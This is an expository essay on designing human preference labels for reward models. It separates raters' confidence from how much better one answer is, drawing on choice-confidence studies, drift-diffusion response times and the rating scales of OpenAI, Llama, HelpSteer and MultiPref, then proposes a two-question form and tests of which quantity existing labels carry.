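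In *Evidence or Confidence*, Lee, Daunizeau and Pezzulo (2023) found the same pattern in data from three other studies with 155 participants in total. They split each person's choices at that person's median confidence and fitted a logistic curve to each half. The average slope was 6.6 for the less confident choices and 15.0 for the more confident ones. For two items that differ by 0.1 on a value scale from 0 to 1, these slopes mean that people choose the higher-rated item 66% of the time when they are less confident and 82% of the time when they are more confident.

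Sorting choices by confidence would make the slope steeper for the confident ones even if every pair were equally noisy. The difference in slopes therefore doesn't show that the less confident choices involved pairs with more than twice the noise, even though the slope in the previous section's formula is 1 divided by the noise scale. In the example above, all the pairs had the same true difference and the same noise, yet the bold rater was right 91% of the time when "sure" and 62% when "unsure". The rater said "sure" when chance had left the evidence far from zero, usually on the correct side.

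De Martino and colleagues explain their result with a model in which evidence for each snack builds up until one total reaches a threshold. Confidence is the winning total's lead at that moment, so it can differ between two runs with the same pair. If the model is right, a confidence rating would describe the individual judgement more than the pair, making it more useful for deciding how far to trust that label than for estimating the pair's noise scale.

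Some evidence suggests that confidence depends partly on the pair being compared. For 19 of the 20 people, the confidence ratings they gave the two times they saw a pair were correlated, even after the researchers allowed for the difference in bids. Part of this correlation could come from differences in value that the bids did not capture.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Someone who is unsure how much they like each of two snacks should be less confident in choosing between them. Lee and Coricelli found this effect in *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making*, but Brus, Aebersold and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar effect in *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* and did not find it.

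Lee and Coricelli asked people how pleased they would be to eat each snack and then "How sure are you about that?", with six possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely". The same people later chose between pairs of snacks and rated their confidence in each choice. After allowing for the difference in value, a one standard deviation increase in the pair's combined certainty went with a 0.068 standard deviation increase in confidence, compared with 0.276 for the value difference. Certainty about the chosen snack had a larger effect than combined certainty (0.132), and certainty about the rejected one had no reliable effect.

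Brus and colleagues inferred how imprecisely people valued foods from the variation between repeated ratings, rather than asking how certain they were of each rating. Their 33 participants rated 64 foods and then, without warning, rated them all again. When the foods in a pair had more variable ratings, people less often chose the one with the higher average rating (a standardised effect of −0.15). Their confidence in their choices was unaffected (0.01), and the data favoured a model with no effect on confidence by a factor of 450.

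Two ratings per food give only a crude measure of variability. If ratings of one food vary twice as much as ratings of another, rating each twice will make the wrong one look more variable about 30% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same measure did predict choices.

Certainty in Lee and Coricelli's study may also have partly reflected how much people liked the snacks. People were more certain about snacks they rated highly (a correlation of 0.254), and the analysis did not include the pair's total value. Brus and colleagues found that total value had a strong effect on confidence (0.28), so people felt surer when choosing between two foods they liked, even though their choices were no more consistent.

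Later studies that controlled for how much people liked the options still found a link between stated certainty and confidence in the choice. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, average certainty about the three options predicted confidence, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, asked 107 people to rate snacks for pleasure and nutrition and to say how sure they were of each rating. People tended to be more confident in their choice when their combined certainty about either quality was higher, and a second experiment with 93 people gave the same result.

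The findings largely agree if stated certainty and variability across repeated ratings measure different things. Lee and Coricelli had a separate group rate snacks three times, and the correlation between certainty and variability was only −0.245. Stated certainty predicts stated confidence but is only weakly related to choices. Lee and Coricelli found that choices followed value slightly more closely when certainty was high, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The study of triplets found no link between certainty and consistency, and Lee and Hare found none for combined certainty about pleasure or nutrition. De Martino and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each bid, and those answers explained the noise in choices less well than confidence in the choice itself.

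Brus and colleagues conclude that people do not notice when their valuations are imprecise. In their model, confidence varied with noise at the later stage, when people compare the two values, and it was higher when people gave proper weight to the option they weren't looking at. Their data could also mean that some departures from the ratings are not errors.

If someone's two ratings of a food both misstate how much they want it, a choice that follows what they want can look inconsistent with the ratings, even though they are right to feel confident in it. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* gives some support to this idea. In that study, values re-estimated from people's choices were a better guide to which decisions were hard than the values people had reported.

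Lee and Hare also found that pleasure counted for much more than nutrition in people's overall ratings of food (0.78 against 0.14), and that certainty about pleasure counted for more than certainty about nutrition in their overall certainty (0.30 against 0.12). Similarly, a rater who cares mostly about tone might feel sure of a choice between answers while having little idea which one is accurate.

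### Measuring metacognition in matters of taste

*Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (Plate, Govil and colleagues, 2025) measures how well people judge their own preferences, and it does not treat any choice as correct. It defines confidence as a person's estimate of how likely they are to make the same choice again. By this definition, the rater who always picks the more professional tone should report high confidence, even on a question about drug doses.

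One study recruited 128 people online. In one task, participants chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. In another, they chose between a certain payment and a lottery, sometimes with part of the odds hidden. After each choice, participants rated from 1 to 4 how confident they were that it reflected their true preference.

The researchers first fit a formula for how each person values money, delay and risk, which gives an estimated difference in value for every choice. They then model confidence as the strength of the evidence divided by the person's own estimate of how noisy it is, which varies from one choice to the next. If the evidence and the true noise are both 1, an estimate of 0.5 for the noise gives a ratio of 2, and an estimate of 2 gives a ratio of 0.5. The researchers call how much this estimate varies meta-uncertainty. When it is high, confidence is a poor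 guide to how reliable the choice was.

Meta-uncertainty in the two preference tasks correlated at 0.58 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80), so people who judged their own choices well in one task tended to do so in the other. Evidence for a link with a visual task was much weaker, meeting the researchers' standard for substantial evidence in only one of four comparisons. The standard method for estimating the meta-d′ ratio gave unstable results on these data.

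Applying the method to AI answers would require an estimate of the difference in value between the two answers in each pair. Unlike payments, answers have no amounts or dates to put into a formula. A reward model could supply the estimates, but if it had learned from the same raters' choices, its errors would affect the measurement too.

### What a fast choice reveals

Response times can be recorded without asking raters to report anything. The drift-diffusion model, which Lee and colleagues describe in its basic form, explains why they might reflect preference intensity. In this model, a person repeatedly samples noisy evidence about which option is better and adds it to a running total. On average, the total moves towards the better option at a speed, called the drift, that is proportional to the difference in value between the options. The person chooses an option when the total reaches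 the threshold on that option's side.

If the drift is $v$, the noise is $s$ and the thresholds are at $a$ and $-a$, then the chance of choosing the better option and the average time to decide are

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2av}{s^2}\right), \qquad T = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The examples below use arbitrary units of time.

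| Situation | Drift | Noise | Threshold | Better option chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Large difference | 2 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Small difference, careful rater | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| Large difference, careful rater | 2 | 1 | 2 | Over 99% | 1.00 |
| Small difference, noisy evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 56% | 0.25 |

With the same noise and threshold, the larger difference produces the faster choice. Response times can also separate intensity from noise when choices alone can't. If the drift and the squared noise are both three times as large as in the top row, the better option still wins 73% of the time, but the average response time falls from 0.92 to 0.31.

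This works only if the threshold stays fixed. A careful rater takes longer over a large difference (1.00) than a hasty rater takes over a small one (0.92). If the drift, the noise and the amount of evidence a rater waits for are all three times as large, the choices and times are exactly the same as in the top row. Grades have the same problem when raters set their cutpoints in units of their own noise.

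Lee and colleagues propose a version of the model in which people similarly stop deliberating when they reach a target level of confidence. The target falls as time passes, so people who take longer settle for a choice with low confidence. In this model, response time therefore mainly reflects confidence.

In the data the researchers pooled, response time correlated more strongly with confidence (−0.30 on average) than with intensity, measured as the difference in value (−0.22), though both correlations were modest. When they divided choices by both measures, the more confident choices were about half a second faster at either level of value difference. Choices with larger differences in value were about 0.3 seconds faster at either level of confidence.

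The link between response time and confidence can also change direction. Within one set of conditions, people tend to be less accurate and less confident in their slower choices, but when they have more time or an incentive to be accurate, they become slower, more accurate and more confident. Under time pressure, mistakes on easy choices can be faster than correct answers. The link can also change with practice. Lee and Coricelli's participants first rated the snacks faster when they felt more certain, but by the third round they were slightly slower when more certain. Developers who use response times in reward-model training therefore need to know who made each choice and under what conditions.

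### From snacks to long answers

Differences in raters' criteria should carry over to long texts, because they come from how people use a scale rather than from what people are judging. In the 2025 study, for example, two people judged the tilt of a pattern about equally well but reported very different levels of confidence.

It also seems likely that raters will reverse their less confident choices more often. The study of chatbots with memory found that "slightly better" choices were reversed more often than "much better" ones, although those grades did not measure confidence. The size of the effect could be different for long answers. The snack experiments also left out people whose data were hard to use. De Martino and colleagues excluded three participants for erratic choices and one for using too little of the confidence scale, and a labelling project may have many raters like them.

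None of these experiments tested whether people feel surer when choosing between two good pieces of writing, as they do with two appealing foods. If they do, keeping only confident labels would remove more comparisons between bad answers than between good ones.

People also know their own taste in snacks better than anyone else does, whereas many rating tasks require knowledge that few people have. When raters compare answers about drug doses, for example, high confidence may mean only that one answer sounded right.

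The response-time findings are the least likely to carry over unchanged to raters comparing written answers. The snack studies found differences of a fraction of a second between choices that took a few seconds. At 240 words a minute, an extra 20-word sentence takes five seconds to read, so differences in answer length could easily hide any effect of preference intensity. Raters may also make up their minds halfway through an answer and keep reading, or skim the second answer after finding a serious mistake in the first.

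## Choosing the question and the answer scale

Labelling projects have asked raters how sure they are, how much better one response is than the other, or both at once. The questions are worded similarly, and each rating becomes a number attached to a pair of responses, so developers can easily train on confidence as if it were intensity.

### What projects have asked

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. Raters compared two short summaries and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that summary A was better than summary B, or the reverse. On this scale, the spelling mistake (pair P) belongs near one end, even though it matters little, and the drug doses (pair Q) belong near the middle.

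Bold and cautious raters use a scale like this differently, so the researchers calculated a separate threshold for each rater. Each threshold was the grade above which the researchers expected the rater's labels to match their own judgement 80% of the time. They used only validation labels above these thresholds to choose between reward models.

They also tried using the thresholds to filter the training data. Lower-confidence labels improved the reward model's accuracy less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

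A rough calculation shows why weak labels can be worth keeping. If a label is right with probability $p$, and each answer was equally likely to be the better one, the label carries

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which answer is better. That is 0.28 bits at 80% and 0.07 bits at 65%, so four of the weaker labels are worth about one of the stronger ones. Deleting them saves nothing once someone has paid for them.

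The small language model in the first section gave the opposite result. Training went better when it used only the 30% of labels the model was most confident about. The other labels may have been nearly random, or wrong in a consistent direction, which would make them harmful and not just weak. Developers should probably test a confidence filter on their own data before relying on it.

For Llama 2, Meta asked raters how strongly they preferred the chosen response, but the lowest grade, "negligibly better / unsure", combined a slight preference with uncertainty. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a revised scale in which all four grades, "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better", describe only the strength of the preference.

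Raters can still be unsure after the word "unsure" is removed from the scale. The question can reasonably be read in two ways, so a rater who cannot check the doses in Q might choose "significantly better", because the right dose is far better than the wrong one, or "marginally better", because they have little confidence in their choice.

Meta trained only on the top two grades and treated them alike, so the scale was just a filter. P would fall below the cutoff. Meta had dropped the margin it used for Llama 2 after seeing its benefit shrink as the data grew.

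For its safety data, Meta also asked whether each response was safe. *Llama 2* reports that the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe in 18% of these pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. A mistaken choice is likely to do the most harm in the first group, and a relative grade alone would not identify those pairs.

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets use a signed scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let raters call Response 1 "much better" (−3), "better" (−2) or "slightly better" (−1), and used the same three grades with positive signs for Response 2. They left out 0 to discourage raters from staying neutral and to make them look harder for small differences.

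Their guidelines define the grades mainly by the size of the difference between responses. "Slightly better" is for minor differences in clarity or formatting when both responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Better" includes cases where one response is clearly worse but still appropriate. "Much better" applies when one response is correct and the other is not. Raters who are unsure about correctness are supposed to search the internet, so the project tries to reduce their doubt before they grade.

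The scale still mixes some doubt with the size of the difference. The definition of "slightly better" also covers matters of personal preference, which depend more on whether other people would agree than on how much better the answer is. The sample pair for "better" is two short answers about renewable energy, with an explanation that "one could consider" the first better. The sample for "slightly better", about photosynthesis, has a firmer explanation. A rater who learns the scale from these examples could conclude that a higher grade doesn't require more certainty, or could be confused.

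The scale also has no grade above "much better", so a pair in which the losing response gives a dangerous drug dose would get the same grade as a pair with less serious errors. In the sample pair for "much better", the prompt asked for a list with lower-case letters as markers, and the losing response used capitals and got some facts about respiration wrong.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kept these options and tied them to the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores, which raters give on a scale from 1 to 5. A difference of 0 to 1 means "slightly better", 1 to 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". The ranges overlap, so a difference of exactly 1 fits two grades. Under these rules a typo may separate two responses that otherwise look equal, which puts P at "slightly better". Q would get no grade, because raters had to flag and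 skip requests for medical advice.

Groups of raters used the same scale differently. Final grades clustered around −2 and 2 for general, science and programming prompts, but around 0 for multilingual prompts, which a different company's raters judged. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection called ShareGPT, may have been easier.

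Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Scale AI, whose raters gave the strong grades, also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2, where grades clustered around 0. The programming prompts came from ShareGPT too, yet their grades were strong. The guidelines also changed between the two datasets. Whatever the cause, "better" may not mean the same thing in different parts of the data.

MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four judgements of each pair, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from other crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues, who trained reward models on it, describe the grade as a "clear" or "slight" preference, with ties allowed. "Slight" describes size, but "clear" can mean either large or obvious. The clean answer in P is obviously better, but only by a small amount, so both grades fit. Raters also stated separate preferences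 for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which can help explain an overall grade but do not measure how sure the rater was.

| Scale | What the words ask about | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Sureness | Near one end | Near the middle |
| Llama 2 | Both | "Negligibly better / unsure" | "Negligibly better / unsure" |
| Llama 3 | Size | "Marginally better" | Top or bottom grade, depending on how the rater treats doubt |
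| HelpSteer2 | Mostly size | "Slightly better" | "Much better", if a search settles the dose |
| HelpSteer3 | Size | "Slightly better" | Skipped |
| MultiPref | Size, with an ambiguous "clear" | "Slight" or "clear" | "Slight", "clear" or a tie |

### What a middle answer can mean

Raters often want to choose neither answer. Kaufmann and colleagues found that 26% of the MultiPref judgements remaining after they removed the longest texts were ties. Raters who choose a button in the middle of the scale can mean at least four different things.

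| What the rater means | What the rater believes about the difference | A sensible use |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | It is almost exactly zero | Train towards a reward gap of zero |
| Too close to tell | It is small, in an unknown direction | Train towards a gap near zero |
| Unable to judge | It may be large, in an unknown direction | Send the pair to someone who can check it |
| Not comparable | Each answer is better in some way, and the rater cannot weigh one against the other | Ask about each quality separately, or leave the pair out |

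Someone who gives any of the top three answers is 50% confident in either choice, so a confidence scale cannot distinguish these answers. They differ in how much better one response might be than the other. Suppose the rater's belief about this difference is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 for "equally good", 0.3 for "too close to tell" and 3 for "unable to judge". An expert who revealed the true difference would then raise the value of the choice by an average of 0.02, 0.12 and 1.2, respectively. A project that uses one button for all three answers does not record which pairs are worth an expert's time.

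"Not comparable" is harder to recognise, because raters may describe it as a tie. One test is to improve one of the answers slightly, for instance by correcting a typo. If the two were exactly equal, the improved answer should now win. If one is a moving poem with no rhymes and the other a dull poem in perfect rhyme, the rater may still have no preference after the correction. (The same can happen when a rater is unable to judge, so it helps to ask why.)

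Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let raters distinguish a tie from a pair they could not compare. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and could choose a clip, mark the two as equally good, or say that they were unable to compare them. The researchers recorded "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and excluded the pairs that raters could not compare.

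With half a vote for each side and a reward gap of $g$, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(g)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest when $g$ is zero. If the rater facing Q presses "equally good", the reward model learns to treat a harmful dose and a safe one as equals. If the rater presses "unable to compare", it learns nothing from the pair, which is much the better outcome.

Christiano and colleagues considered ties informative as long as they were not too common. Kaufmann and colleagues ignored the ties in MultiPref, but noted that ties could be evidence of small differences. That would work for ties that mean "equally good" or "too close to tell", but not for the other two kinds.

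HelpSteer2 contains zeros that no rater chose. For each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar grades and rounded the result. Two grades of −1 and one of 1 average to −0.33, which becomes 0. About 22% of the pairs ended up at 0 in this way, and the researchers excluded them from training as "low-confidence preferences". But all three raters may have been sure of their choices, since the zero results from disagreement between them.

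Some ties remain even when raters are forced to choose. In HelpSteer2, 7.6% of the written explanations did not state which response was better, and some of these called the two equal even though the form had no such option. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, the combined grades still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of those preferences would probably have been lost if raters could have selected a tie.

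Both HelpSteer forms include the option "Neither response is valid". In the sample pair, the prompt is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco, and the responses are 8 pm and 10 pm. The rater can be certain that both are wrong. Such pairs show that the model needs better answers, so they should have a separate button from pairs the rater can't judge.

### Deciding on the form

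The main argument for asking two questions is that estimating both preference intensity and confidence from one kind of grade requires repeated judgements and shared cutpoints, and most projects have neither. With a second question, each rater reports both directly, though imperfectly.

One question may still be enough when developers have a single use for the answers. If they only want to find labels that are probably wrong, they can ask raters about confidence and leave out intensity. But they should not later use those confidence ratings to set a margin meant to reflect intensity.

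Another way to measure intensity is to score each answer separately and subtract one score from the other. This makes raters apply the same standard to every answer, but it misses preferences between answers with the same score. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that preferences derived from separate scores worked poorly for training Bradley–Terry models. They suspect that people have different expectations when they judge answers one at a time.

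How much a second question adds to rating time depends on how long raters spend on each pair. In HelpSteer3, the conversation before the responses averages 2,638 characters and each response 1,695, so a rater reads about 6,000 characters, or 1,000 words, per pair. At 240 words a minute that takes just over four minutes. A five-second question adds about 2% to that, far less than an extra rater would. Christiano's raters took only three to five seconds to compare two clips, so the same question would have at least doubled their time.

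The choice should come first, because the questions about confidence and size of preference both refer to it. Confidence should probably come next, while the rater still remembers what made the choice easy or hard. If size comes before confidence, a rater who has just written "much better" may feel obliged to sound sure. This is a guess, and a pilot could test it by giving half the raters these two questions in the opposite order.

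Three or four grades are probably enough to record the size of a preference. If differences are spread evenly over a range and raters sort them into $k$ grades of equal width, the grades retain $1-1/k^2$ of the variance, which is 89% for three grades, 94% for four and 99% for nine. Each additional grade also adds a cutpoint that raters may place differently.

Percentages suit confidence because developers can check them against outcomes. About 80% of the labels that a rater marks 80% should turn out to be right. With a scale of words or numbered points, someone first has to find out what each grade means for each rater, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they compared raters' labels with their own.

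Percentages are a poor choice for measuring intensity. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes replacing the options "left", "right" and "equal" with a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 favours the left clip, 1 favours the right one and values in between express weaker preferences. The scale is meant to record how much better one clip is, but a rater could easily read 0.7 as a 70% chance that the right clip is better, and a training program that expects probabilities would use it that way too.

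Verbal labels for intensity work better if they come with consequences and examples. Raters have to invent their own standard for "much better", whereas "the other answer would mislead the user" gives them one. The example pairs should include some like P, where a tiny difference is obvious, and some like Q, where a large difference is hard to judge. If every large difference in the examples is also obvious, raters have no reason to treat intensity and confidence as separate questions.

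A "cannot judge" option keeps guesses from being recorded as real judgements, but raters can also use it to avoid work. They have more reason to do so if they earn a fixed sum per pair, because hard pairs take longer for the same pay. OpenAI instead paid its raters by the hour. Skipping also removes mostly hard pairs from the data, and these may be the ones for which the reward model most needs labels. It therefore seems better for raters to flag pairs they find hard to judge and still give an answer where they can.

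### A form with two questions

The form below follows these choices. Raters first choose answer A or B, then answer two questions about the choice.

1. **How likely is it that you have chosen the better answer?** 50% (a coin flip), 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%.
2. **Suppose you have chosen the better answer. How much better is it?**
   - *Trivially:* a typo or slightly nicer formatting.
   - *Somewhat:* clearer or more complete, but either answer would do.
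   - *Greatly:* the other answer fails at the task or misleads the user.
   - *Critically:* the other answer could cause serious harm.

Raters can tick a box beside the questions labelled "I don't have the knowledge to check this" and still answer them. Instead of choosing between the answers, they can press one of three buttons: "equally good", "each is better in a different way and I can't weigh them", or "neither answer is usable". A rater who finds the answers too close to tell which is better picks one, marks 50% and chooses "trivially".

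| | Pair P | Pair Q |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The answer without the spelling mistake | The answer with the lower dose |
| How likely to be right | 99% | 70% |
| How much better, if right | Trivially | Critically |
| Lacks the knowledge to check | No | Yes |

The two pairs now have different labels in every row. A developer could keep P as a reliable record of a tiny improvement and send Q to a pharmacist.

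Without the word "suppose" in the size question, doubt would shrink the rater's answer. In the numerical example from the second section, the rater's belief about Q had a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3. If the choice is right, the expected difference is about 3.0, twice the overall mean, because the cases in which the choice is wrong no longer lower the average. For P, the answer is about 0.5 with or without the supposition.

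The price is that developers who want the overall expected difference have to work it out. Let $p$ be the stated confidence and $d$ the difference if the choice is right. If the rater would lose about as much by being wrong as they gain by being right, the expected difference is roughly

$$p\,d-(1-p)\,d=(2p-1)\,d.$$

At 69% confidence, this gives about 1.2 for Q, compared with the true 1.5. The formula also needs a number for each grade of size. The words don't specify one, so someone on the project has to decide whether a critical difference is worth, say, ten trivial ones or ten thousand.

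The second question adds nothing if raters simply match its answer to the first. After a few hundred pairs, a rater in a hurry may pair 99% with "greatly" and 60% with "trivially" out of habit. A correlation between the answers doesn't prove this is happening, since large differences are often easier to see. It is more suspicious if a rater never marks a trivial difference as certain or a critical one as doubtful.

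Raters may also use the grades differently. Some will mark 99% whenever they have a preference, and others will hardly ever go above 80%. Thresholds or corrections for each rater can help with confidence if the project has enough pairs with trusted answers. Differences in the use of "somewhat" and "greatly" are harder to correct because they can't be checked against how often the rater is right, so the project has to rely mainly on the examples to keep raters consistent.

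How the project responds to raters' answers can also distort them. Raters will report higher percentages if they learn that low ones prompt a query from a supervisor, and they will stop ticking the knowledge box if doing so means they are given fewer pairs. Rewording the form cannot prevent this, so the project has to ensure that raters are not penalised for an honest "70%, and I can't check it".

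## Testing which quantity the collected labels carry

Most existing preference datasets have a single grade per judgement, and developers can't go back and ask the raters a second question. They can still test which quantity the grades recorded. The test that needs the fewest resources reuses labels a project already has, and the one that needs the most involves training several reward models.

### Predicting a withheld rater

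If several people graded the same pair, a developer can hide one person's label and check how well the others predict it. Khorasani and colleagues did this with HelpSteer3. They hid one rater at a time and kept the case only if all the remaining raters preferred the same response. They then averaged the magnitudes of the remaining grades and recorded whether the hidden rater agreed with the others about which response was better.

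For example, NVIDIA's dataset page, *HelpSteer 3*, includes a pair of JavaScript programs compared by three raters. One rater called the first program "slightly better" (1), another "better" (2) and the third "much better" (3). Hiding the 3 leaves an average of 1.5, hiding the 2 leaves 2, and hiding the 1 leaves 2.5, so this pair adds one vote to each row of the results.

| Average of the other raters' grades | Hidden votes | Hidden rater agreed |
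|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest grades than for the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). The difference was 4.2 points in a larger part of the data, which had 57,566 hidden votes.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger grades predict more reproducible choices, but they acknowledge that their audit cannot distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise. Choices depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise, so doubling the gap would raise agreement as much as halving the noise. Strong grades could therefore mark pairs in which one response is much better, or pairs in which the difference is merely clearer.

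A more basic problem is also that the filtering of HelpSteer3 guarantees the 100% in the other two rows. Before releasing the dataset, Wang and colleagues kept the three grades that agreed most on each pair, and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than 2 points. The scale has no 0, so the only opposing grades within 2 points of each other are −1 and 1. A hidden rater could therefore disagree about which response was better only when all three raters had chosen "slightly better".

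The published totals fit this explanation. A pair on which all three raters prefer the same response supplies three hidden votes. A split pair supplies one, because hiding either rater in the majority leaves two who disagree. The 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split pairs therefore supply 7,165 votes, the same number as in the audit.

Even meaningless grades would pass this audit. Suppose three raters each pick the better response 80% of the time and choose their grades uniformly at random. Without a filter, the hidden rater agrees with the other two 76% of the time when those two pick the same response, whatever their grades. With the filter, agreement rises to 96.7% when the other two grades average 1 to 1.5, and to 100% when they average more. The close match with the real 96.35% is partly coincidence, since the filter would remove 46% of the hypothetical pairs, probably far more than it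 removed from HelpSteer3. But the filter would produce some increase in agreement from weak grades to strong ones for any raters who sometimes disagree.

Wang and colleagues report that this kind of filter removed 10% of the pairs in the earlier HelpSteer2 data and raised weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.843. In their example, four raters gave a pair grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3, and the pair is dropped because the three closest grades span 4 points. Pairs with such strong disagreement are the ones that would lower agreement at high grades.

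A better test applies the same idea to pairs that everyone graded "slightly better", whichever response they preferred. If grades measure intensity, many of these pairs should resemble the spelling-mistake pair (pair P), and raters should nearly always choose the same response. If grades measure confidence, a low grade means doubt, and raters should often split. Results in between would suggest a mixture, though raters can also agree because they share a bias.

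In the HelpSteer3 audit, the average grade in the top row of the table was 1.229, which implies that about 1,750 of that row's votes came from cases where both visible raters had said "slightly better". The hidden rater agreed in about 93% of these. This is weaker evidence for intensity than it looks, because the filter had already removed hidden raters who gave the other response a 2 or a 3. The public release has at most three grades per pair, so only NVIDIA could repeat the audit on the original labels.

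### Adding up differences

If the labels measure preference intensity, they should roughly add up. For example, if answer A is graded one step better than B, and B one step better than C, then A should be graded about two steps better than C. This test requires three answers to the same prompt and grades for all three pairs.

Existing data rarely contain such triples. Khorasani and colleagues found a closed loop of comparisons for only one of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data, and for none in HelpSteer2. A new test with 200 prompts would need 600 comparisons, which would still be fairly cheap to collect.

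The prediction of two steps needs a correction, because each grade covers a range of sizes. Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0 to 2 and "better" covers 2 to 4. Two differences of 0.5 add up to 1, which is still "slightly better", while two of 1.5 add up to 3, which is "better". If slight differences are spread evenly between 0 and 2, half of the sums exceed 2, so even perfect intensity grades would average 1.5 steps for A over C rather than 2. Scoring each grade by the middle of its range (1, 3 and 5) fixes this if the ranges are equally wide. The prediction also fails at the top of the scale, because two "much better" steps can only add up to "much better".

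Labels that pass the test may still carry confidence. If every pair is equally noisy, confidence also adds up once it is converted into standard deviations. For example, a rater who is 84% sure that A beats B and 84% sure that B beats C is one standard deviation from indifference on each pair. Adding these gives two standard deviations for A over C, which corresponds to being 98% sure.

The test becomes informative when the noise differs between pairs. A project can arrange this by making B a near copy of A. Let A be a correct answer about a drug dose, B the same answer with a spelling mistake, and C an answer that recommends the wrong dose. With the numbers used earlier for P and Q, a rater's beliefs might look like this:

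| Comparison | Expected difference | Uncertainty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (spelling mistake) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 99% |
| B over C (wrong dose) | 1.5 | 3 | 69% |
| A over C (both) | 2.0 | 3 | 75% |

Unlike the expected differences, the confidences don't add up. They correspond to 2.5 standard deviations for A over B and 0.5 for B over C, but 0.67 for A over C rather than 3. A rater grading confidence will therefore grade A over C much lower than A over B, even though A beats C by more. A rater grading intensity will grade A over C higher. Comparing these two grades works even when the grades are unevenly spaced, so it is probably more useful than checking whether they add up exactly.

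If the grades record a mixture of intensity and confidence, the two comparisons would be graded closer together. A developer should choose the triples before seeing any grades, because selecting those in which both steps received a 1 would include steps graded low by chance as well as steps with small differences.

### Changing size and doubt separately

In existing pairs, large differences are often easy to see, so preference intensity and rater confidence tend to rise together. No analysis of these pairs can remove that link, but an experiment can by changing one quantity at a time.

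Suppose raters compare two answers that differ only in the dose they recommend for an unfamiliar drug. The experimenters know which dose is right because they altered the other one. In half the pairs, the wrong dose would cause a mild headache, and in the other half, heart failure. All raters learn what the wrong dose would do, but only half receive a reference sheet with the right dose. The severity of the error should change intensity, and the reference sheet should change confidence.

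All raters need to be told the consequences, because those without the sheet would otherwise be unsure about the size of the difference as well as its direction, and even a pure intensity grade would change.

The numbers below are invented. They are average grades on a scale from 1 ("slightly better") to 3 ("much better"), regardless of which answer the rater chose.

| What raters are grading | Mild error, with sheet | Serious error, with sheet | Mild error, no sheet | Serious error, no sheet |
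|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| An equal mixture | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Size discounted for doubt | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Pure intensity grades depend only on the severity of the error, and pure confidence grades depend only on whether the sheet is present. In the mixture, each factor changes the grade by 0.7, and severity has the same effect with or without the sheet.

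The last row describes raters who judge the size of the difference but shrink their grade when they are unsure. If they are 60% sure without the sheet, the formula from the previous section, $(2p-1)d$, leaves only a fifth of the difference. The severity of the error then raises the grade by 1.4 with the sheet and by about 0.3 without it. A team that ran only the two conditions with a serious error would see the grade fall from 2.6 with the sheet to 1.3 without it, and might wrongly conclude that raters were grading only their confidence.

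An equal mixture of intensity and confidence can arise in two ways. Each rater may weigh both quantities, or half of the raters may grade intensity while the other half grade confidence. Both cases give the same averages, so each rater should judge several pairs in every condition to tell them apart. A project with two groups of raters could correct the grades by group or retrain one group, but a project whose raters all mix the two quantities needs to ask them a different question.

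If grades within a condition have a standard deviation of 0.8, then 64 independent grades per condition give a standard error of 0.1 for the overall effects of severity and the sheet, and 0.2 for their interaction. About 256 grades in total are enough to distinguish the four patterns in the table, though more subtle mixtures would need more. The experimenters should also check that raters choose the right dose more often when they have the sheet. If they don't, the sheet did not reduce their doubt, and an unchanged grade doesn't show which quantity the labels carry.

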